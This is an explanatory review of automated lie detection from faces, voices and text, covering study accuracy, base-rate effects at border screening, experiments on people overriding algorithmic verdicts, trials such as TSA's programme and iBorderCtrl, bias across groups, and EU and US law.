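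Despite those numbers, their review is cautious. They refused to rank the studies by accuracy because the datasets and experiments differ so much. They judged the risk of bias to be high and considered commercial use premature. About 70% of the data came from staged situations, and they found no reports of methods tested under real-world conditions. *Can lies be faked?* quotes a similar judgment by Belavadi and colleagues, who found "insufficient evidence" that such systems would be accurate enough in real use.

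In *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions*, Andrews, Smart and Birhane compare lie detection from faces with physiognomy, the old practice of reading character from appearance, and use Tsuchiya's study as an example. They object to treating a classifier's accuracy on its test data, which they don't dispute, as proof that it has measured deception, because the same pattern could have many other causes.

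Andrews and colleagues give examples of how easily this happens. Researchers trained one classifier to identify criminals from identity photographs and reported nearly 90% accuracy. In the few photographs they published, the criminals wore black T-shirts and looked unhappy, while the other men wore white collars and smiled. Another classifier seemed to recognise sexual orientation from faces, but the strongest clues turned out to be head tilt and camera angle. Tsuchiya and colleagues claimed that machine learning removed human bias from their method. Andrews and colleagues reject this kind of claim because people still choose the data and the labels. The labels in the courtroom collection, for example, depend partly on what juries decided.

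The comparison with physiognomy fits lie detection less well than it fits the other examples. Andrews and colleagues quote a definition of physiognomy that covers only lasting features, not temporary signs of emotion. Most lie detectors look for temporary changes in the face and voice, and lying could plausibly cause some of them. Researchers can also assign people to lie, but they can't assign people to be criminals. A well-designed experiment can therefore rule out many of the alternative explanations that undermine the studies of photographs.

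On new collections, LieNet, PECL and the second and third teams in the 2026 challenge did little or no better than the baseline, as expected if they had learned only the quirks of their training data. DecepGPT and the winning team did better, which suggests that some classifiers learn more than that. But their scores of 57% to 71% are not evidence that accuracies above 90% will hold in new settings. It is also unclear what the successful systems detected. On a game show, it could be the effort of inventing a story, or just the way comedians perform one.

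## What the error rates mean for screening, interviews and courts

How much to trust a detector's result depends on its accuracy and on the base rate, the share of liars among the people tested. A detector that gives police useful leads can be nearly useless at an airport, even if it is equally accurate in both places.

### The same detector at two base rates

Suppose 1,000 travellers pass a checkpoint and 20 of them lie about something that matters. A detector that correctly classifies 70% of liars and 70% of honest people flags 14 of the liars. It also flags 30% of the 980 honest travellers, which is 294 people. Only 14 of the 308 people it flags, or 4.5%, have lied.

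Now suppose police use the detector on 1,000 suspects, half of whom lie. It flags 350 liars and 150 honest people, so 70% of the people it flags are lying.

For comparison, *How human judgment impairs automated deception detection performance* (Kleinberg and Verschuere, 2020) gives realistic error rates for a truth-biased human. Participants read short written answers about people's plans for the coming week, and they caught 24% of the lies and accepted 78% of the truths. The table assumes that each judge's error rates are the same in both settings.

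| | Detector, 20 liars | Human, 20 liars | Detector, 500 liars | Human, 500 liars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liars flagged | 14 | 5 | 350 | 120 |
| Honest people flagged | 294 | 216 | 150 | 110 |
| Share of flagged people who lied | 4.5% | 2.2% | 70% | 52% |
| Accuracy | 70% | 77% | 70% | 51% |

At the checkpoint, the human is more accurate than the detector, even though the human can barely tell liars from honest people. Someone who waved everyone through would be 98% accurate. Accuracy is a poor guide when liars are rare, so an agency needs to know both error rates.

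The effect of a flag is easiest to see in odds:

odds that a flagged person lied = odds before the test × (share of liars flagged / share of honest people flagged)

For the 70% detector, the fraction in brackets is 0.70 / 0.30, or about 2.3. A flag at the checkpoint raises the odds that a traveller is lying from 1 to 49 to about 1 to 21, so a flagged traveller is still very probably honest. For a flagged traveller to be as likely to be lying as honest, the fraction would have to be 49. A detector that caught 70% of liars could flag only 1.4% of honest travellers to reach that figure. On the usual bell-curve assumptions, this requires an AUC of 0.97, compared with 0.77 for the 70% detector.

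The agency could raise the cut-off so that the detector flags only 5% of honest travellers. On the same assumptions, it would then flag 49 honest people and five or six of the 20 liars. Nine in ten flags would still be wrong, and most of the liars would get through.

Even 70% accuracy is a generous assumption for voice and face. Levitan's voice classifier was right 58% of the time with unfamiliar speakers. If 20 of 1,000 travellers were lying, a detector with that accuracy for both liars and honest people would flag about 12 liars and 412 honest travellers. About 2.7% of the people it flagged would be liars, compared with 2% if travellers were picked at random.

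### When a person sees the verdict

Developers usually propose that the software advise an officer, who then decides. Khan, Crockett and colleagues (2021), in *Deception in the eyes of deceiver*, present a face-based detector and say such systems should be used only with a human in the loop. Human review helps only if people can recognise the software's mistakes, and most experiments testing this have used text.

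Kleinberg and Verschuere's text classifier was right 69% of the time by itself. When participants could adjust its estimate freely on a slider, accuracy fell to 51%. Averaged over about three people per statement, their judgments corrected 51 of the classifier's mistakes but overturned 114 of its correct verdicts. Other participants, who could move the slider by at most 10 points out of 100, were right 67% of the time, mainly because the limit kept them from overturning many correct verdicts. People didn't improve accuracy even on the statements the classifier was least certain about.

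Most of the human changes shifted the judgment towards truthful. At the checkpoint with 20 liars, the classifier alone would flag 15 liars and 392 honest travellers. If people could freely override it, those figures would fall to 5 and 235, sparing about 157 honest travellers but letting ten more liars through.

von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024), in *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, looked at willingness to accuse. Each of 2,040 participants read one written statement about someone's weekend plans. They earned £0.50 for a correct verdict, and knew that half of the statements were lies and that an accusation could cost the writer a bonus. Without an algorithm, 19% accused the writer of lying. When everyone saw the algorithm's verdict, 30% did.

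Another group could buy the verdict for £0.05, and about a third did. When the algorithm classified the statement as a lie, 85% of these buyers made an accusation, compared with 40% of people who received the same verdict without asking for it. The buyers were not clearly more likely to accuse to begin with. In a further group, where the researchers accepted requests but withheld the verdict, 28% of those who had asked for it made an accusation, compared with 21% of the rest, a difference that could be due to chance.

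The algorithm caught 81% of the lies but also labelled 47% of the truths as lies. An official who followed the results of such a tool would accuse nearly half of the honest people it assessed.

*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) used invented AI verdicts to control the quality of the advice. The 373 participants were told that the AI was either 54% or 89% accurate, and saw its verdict and confidence for ten written statements. The more accurate AI had an AUC of 0.90 by itself, but the people it advised reached only 0.76. When it judged a statement to be a lie, participants' ratings were on average 17 points closer to "truthful" than the AI's on a 100-point scale. When it judged a statement truthful, their ratings were only 3 points closer to "lie".

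The researchers also found that people's judgments departed further from the AI's when it was more confident, especially when it predicted a lie. This is partly arithmetic, since someone who ignored the AI and always left the slider in the middle would be 5 points away from a low-confidence verdict and 45 points away from a very confident one. But that can't explain why people resisted predictions of lying so much more than predictions of truth. This difference fits truth bias and a reluctance to call someone a liar. Setionago (2026) notes in *Humans actively undermine AI lie detectors* that participants also had no financial incentive to be accurate.

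Voice and face have been studied less. In *Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback*, Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2025) trained a model on clips from *Golden Balls*, a British game show in which two contestants talk briefly and then secretly choose to "split" or "steal" a prize averaging over £13,000. Nearly all say they will split, but 46% steal. The model used facial expressions, pitch, loudness and wording, as well as the contestant's age and gender and the size of the prize. It predicted the choice correctly 65.6% of the time on 128 clips it had not trained on, compared with 53.5% for people.

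Contestants may change their minds after talking, so those who stole the prize had not necessarily lied. The model's lead is also weak evidence that it can read faces, because age and the prize were two of its most important inputs, and older contestants were much less likely to steal. A border agency could likewise improve its predictions by scoring travellers partly by age, without detecting anything in their behaviour.

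In a second experiment, participants watched 20 clips, and the researchers flagged four of them as very likely to end in a steal or very likely to end in a split. Three of the four flags were correct. People who had already formed an opinion mostly kept it. For clips flagged as likely steals, 61% of guesses were right when the flag came before the clip, 47% when it came afterwards, and 41% without flags.

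| Study | Material | Machine alone | People alone | People with the machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kleinberg and Verschuere | Text | 69% | 50% | 51%, or 67% with limited changes |
| von Schenk and colleagues | Text | 67% | 46% | 56% when everyone saw the verdict |
| Loconte and colleagues | Text, invented verdicts | AUC 0.90 | – | AUC 0.76 |
| Serra-Garcia and Gneezy | Video with sound, plus age, gender and prize | 66% | 54% | About 5 points better with early flags |

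Advice often improved people's judgments, but people with advice did not outperform the advice itself in any of these experiments. Even with early flags, viewers judged about 61% to 67% of the flagged clips correctly, while the flags were correct for about 75%. Another possible problem is that listeners in Tutul's small study of recorded speech trusted a poor classifier about as much as a better one.

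Screening officers are more likely to follow a score they see before the interview, even when it is wrong, but more likely to ignore one they see afterwards, even when it is right. None of the four experiments tested trained officers who could question the person and check the answers, which is where human judgment is most likely to help.

### Trials at airports and borders

The largest programme relied on human observers. From fiscal year 2007, the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) stationed officers at airports to watch for signs of stress, fear or deception, such as how a passenger swallowed or how wide their eyes were. By 2013, the programme had cost about $900 million. *Aviation Security* (2013), a report by Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found no adequate evidence that the signs could identify dangerous passengers. Of the 25 officers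 the auditors interviewed, 21 said that some of the signs were subjective, and the share of passengers officers referred for extra checks varied widely between airports.

The government's own validation study concluded that officers found high-risk passengers more often than random selection did. But the officers knew which passengers had been picked at random, and may have searched them less thoroughly. The agency also collected data unevenly, adding airports partway through the study.

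TSA later cut its list from 94 signs to 36 and offered 178 sources to support them. In *Aviation Security* (2017), GAO judged that only three of the sources provided valid evidence and that 28 of the 36 signs had no such support. Most of the sources were news articles, opinion pieces, presentations and screenshots of medical websites. TSA ended the standalone programme in fiscal year 2017 and moved the officers into ordinary screening.

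Software would at least apply the same rule at every airport. This was part of the reasoning for iBorderCtrl, a €4.5 million EU research project. It ran pilots with border police in Hungary, Latvia and Greece until August 2019. Travellers answered questions from an animated policeman on their own computers while software analysed their faces through the webcam. A guard at the border then saw a score out of 100.

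The Intercept's *We Tested Europe’s New Lie Detector for Travelers* (2019) describes a reporter's test of the system at the Serbian-Hungarian border. She answered all 16 questions honestly, but the system classified four answers as false and gave her a score of 48. A Hungarian policeman said that the system recommended further checks, though nobody carried them out. She learned the result only by filing a data access request.

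The reporter's result matches the 75% accuracy that the developers reported from a test of 32 people, though one case can't establish an error rate. If the detector is right about 75% of honest answers, a traveller who answers 16 questions truthfully will get an average of four wrong verdicts, the number the reporter got. If the errors are independent, about six in ten honest travellers will get four or more. Any system that asks many questions therefore needs a rule for how many suspicious answers justify a check, and a test of that rule on whole interviews.

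The project's official summary, CORDIS's *Intelligent Portable Border Control System*, says the work "validated the basic concept" but gives no accuracy figure for the deception test. The test was one of several components, alongside document and identity checks. Khan and colleagues explain that the overall risk score gave little weight to immature tools and excluded results based on poor data. This would have reduced both the harm from wrong verdicts and the benefit of correct ones.

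Outsiders have struggled to examine the evidence. In March 2019 Patrick Breyer, a civil liberties activist who later became a member of the European Parliament, sued for the iBorderCtrl project's documents. His *iBorderCtrl* reports that in 2021 an EU court granted partial access to material on the reliability, ethics and legality of such technology in general, but allowed details of the system itself to be withheld to protect commercial interests. Biometric Update's *EU court rules research can be trade secret* reports that judges later rejected his appeal for fuller disclosure. The European Commission's answer to a *Parliamentary question* (2020) describes iBorderCtrl as completed research, so the pilots are not evidence that the EU adopted the detector.

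AVATAR, an interview kiosk from the University of Arizona, uses an animated officer and sensors that record the traveller's voice, face and eyes. Frontex, the EU's border agency, has funded deception-detection research at the university since 2009, according to *EU project iBorderCtrl* (2021). Accuracy is hard to measure at a working border because officials rarely find out whether a flagged traveller lied, and seldom investigate travellers the machine clears. Researchers can use a pilot project to test whether the equipment works and queues keep moving, but they have to use role-play to measure accuracy because they can't tell how many liars got through in the pilot.

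The US Defense Department has recently distanced itself from some of this technology. In *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?* (2026), Sternstein describes declassified slides and earlier official statements about AI tools that would judge trustworthiness from text, voices and faces. After Defense News asked about critics' concerns, the department's security-vetting agency said in a statement, reported by the outlet on 5 October 2026, that current research on modernising the polygraph involves no facial action coding, micro-expression analysis, vocal analysis or generative AI.

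The agency gave no scientific reason and said it would keep monitoring new techniques. It also didn't address other models in the slides that were meant to find deceptive patterns in spoken and written language. So the statement rules out voice and face analysis in one current project, but not automated lie detection in general.

### The case for assisted screening

Supporters' case for a detector doesn't depend on it being right about every traveller, because border police can question only some people at length and need some way to choose them. iBorderCtrl's developers hoped that checks before arrival would speed up crossings for honest travellers, reduce officers' workload and make decisions less subjective.

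In the checkpoint example, officers who interviewed 308 travellers at random would meet about six of the 20 liars. If they interviewed the 308 whom the 70% detector flagged, they would meet 14. That is a real gain if the interview is short and polite and can uncover the lie.

A good interview could also remove many of the false alarms. Verschuere's four interviewers, who scored how detailed each account was, correctly classified 67% of liars and 91% of truth tellers. If officers were as accurate with the flagged travellers, and the errors of the two stages were unrelated, they would suspect about nine liars and 26 honest people. Interviewing all 1,000 travellers would catch about 13 liars, but it would also cast suspicion on 88 honest people and take more than three times as many interviews.

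This is the best argument for assisted screening, but no field trial has shown the figures it depends on. The interview result came from 44 people, and at the more realistic 58%, a detector's list would contain only about a third more liars than a random list of the same length. The stages may also make the same errors. A frightened but honest traveller could set off the detector and then give the officer a hesitant account with little detail, particularly if the officer already knew the score.

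A worthwhile trial would send some flagged travellers and some randomly chosen ones to officers who didn't know which were which, then compare how many lies the officers could prove. Officers in TSA's validation study weren't blinded in this way. The trial would also need to count the honest travellers each method delayed.

Ray Bull, a professor of criminal investigation, told The Intercept that iBorderCtrl was "not credible" because there was no evidence that tiny facial movements accurately measure lying. Better evidence could in principle answer him, but it wouldn't satisfy people who object to machines that expose private thoughts. They might consider an accurate detector worse than a bad one. *Deception Project*, from ROC HCI, a research group that builds algorithms to judge credibility, recommends a general ban on accurate technologies for exposing thoughts and a ban on offensive uses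 of accurate technologies for measuring truthfulness.

Making screening voluntary doesn't fully rule out discrimination, although iBorderCtrl's website argued that it did. If guards treat a refusal as suspicious, or if refusing means a longer queue, travellers have a reason to take part even if they don't want to.

### Who is wrongly flagged

An overall error rate can hide large differences between groups. Suppose a detector flags 30% of honest people in one group. If honest people in another group score a quarter of a standard deviation higher because of how they normally speak or move, the same cut-off would flag 39% of them. Shifts of that size are easy to imagine, because lying itself raised maximum pitch by only about a tenth of a standard deviation in the Columbia interviews.

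The measuring software can introduce such differences before any classifier receives the data. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy report that FaceReader, the program they used to analyze faces, is less accurate for non-Caucasian faces, children and people over 65. Most of their contestants were white adults under 65, so their results don't show how the model would perform on the full range of people at an airport. Poor readings could make honest people look suspicious, or make everyone in a group look alike, so that its liars go undetected.

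Culture and language can also change the signals of deception, as they did with pitch in the Columbia interviews. A classifier trained mostly on one group may therefore miss lies in another, even if it measures both groups' faces and voices equally well.

iBorderCtrl's test included fewer Asian and Arab participants than white Europeans, and fewer women than men. With only 32 people in total, it couldn't have measured group differences even if it had been balanced. An error rate of 30% measured on ten people has a margin of error of nearly 30 percentage points. Khan and colleagues describe their own recordings as part of an effort to collect more data on gender and ethnicity, and warn readers not to treat their observations as scientific conclusions.

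Published tests seldom report error rates for disabled people, though there are obvious reasons to expect errors. A stammer adds repetitions and pauses, Parkinson's disease can reduce facial movement, and many autistic people make less eye contact than interviewers expect. Comparing each person's answers with a sample of their own honest speech could account for some of these differences, but a brief border check leaves little time to collect one. Without tests on disabled people, nobody can say how large the error rates would be, or whether classifiers would more often flag honest people or miss liars.

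Human judges aren't neutral either. LieCatcher's raters trusted native English speakers more than native Mandarin speakers. A fair assessment would compare the software's group differences with those of the officers it would assist. If a biased score reinforces an officer's bias, the combination could be worse than either alone.

### What the law allows

The European Union's AI Act classes AI "polygraphs or similar tools" as high-risk when police, migration or border authorities use them and other EU or national law permits that use. It does not ban lie detectors outright. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check their data for bias, document accuracy and make human oversight possible. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments adopted that year postponed them to 2 December 2027.

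Since 2 February 2025, the Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The Commission's guidelines extend the ban to job applicants, so an employer could not lawfully use software that infers fear from a candidate's face. It is less clear whether the ban covers a system that gives only a "deception score", because the ban mentions only emotions, while the Act's definition of an emotion recognition system also covers intentions. That definition applies only to systems that use biometric data, such as faces and voices, so it would not cover a detector that analyses only transcripts.

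Outside workplaces and schools, emotion recognition generally counts as high-risk and is subject to the same postponed duties. Organisations that use it must also tell the people exposed to it, except in some lawful criminal investigations. The required human oversight may protect people less than it appears to, since participants in the override experiments often missed the software's mistakes.

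In the United States, the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from requiring or requesting lie detector tests. Its definition of a lie detector covers polygraphs, voice stress analysers and similar devices used to form an opinion about someone's honesty, so a voice or face classifier sold for that purpose would very probably count. The exceptions for some security and drug companies, and for investigations of theft and similar losses, permit only polygraphs. Federal, state and local governments are exempt as employers, so the Defense Department can test its own staff.

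American courts have been wary of lie detectors for a century. In *Frye v. United States* (1923), an appeals court excluded a deception test based on blood pressure because scientists did not generally accept it. In *United States v. Scheffer* (1998), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on polygraph evidence in military trials, citing the lack of consensus about its reliability. In civilian trials, many states exclude polygraph results, some admit them if both sides agree, and New Mexico admits them more freely.

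Federal judges deciding whether to admit expert evidence consider whether anyone has tested the method, how often it is wrong and whether specialists accept it. Voice and face classifiers have many published error rates, but the rates change with the recordings, the speakers and how researchers divide the data. A judge therefore cannot assume that any of these rates applies to a particular witness.

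Even a valid test would add little. Suppose a juror thinks, based on the other evidence, that there is a 50% chance a witness is lying. A flag from a detector that is right 58% of the time should raise that probability to 58%. If the detector was responding to a shaky voice that the juror had already noticed, the flag should raise the probability by less.
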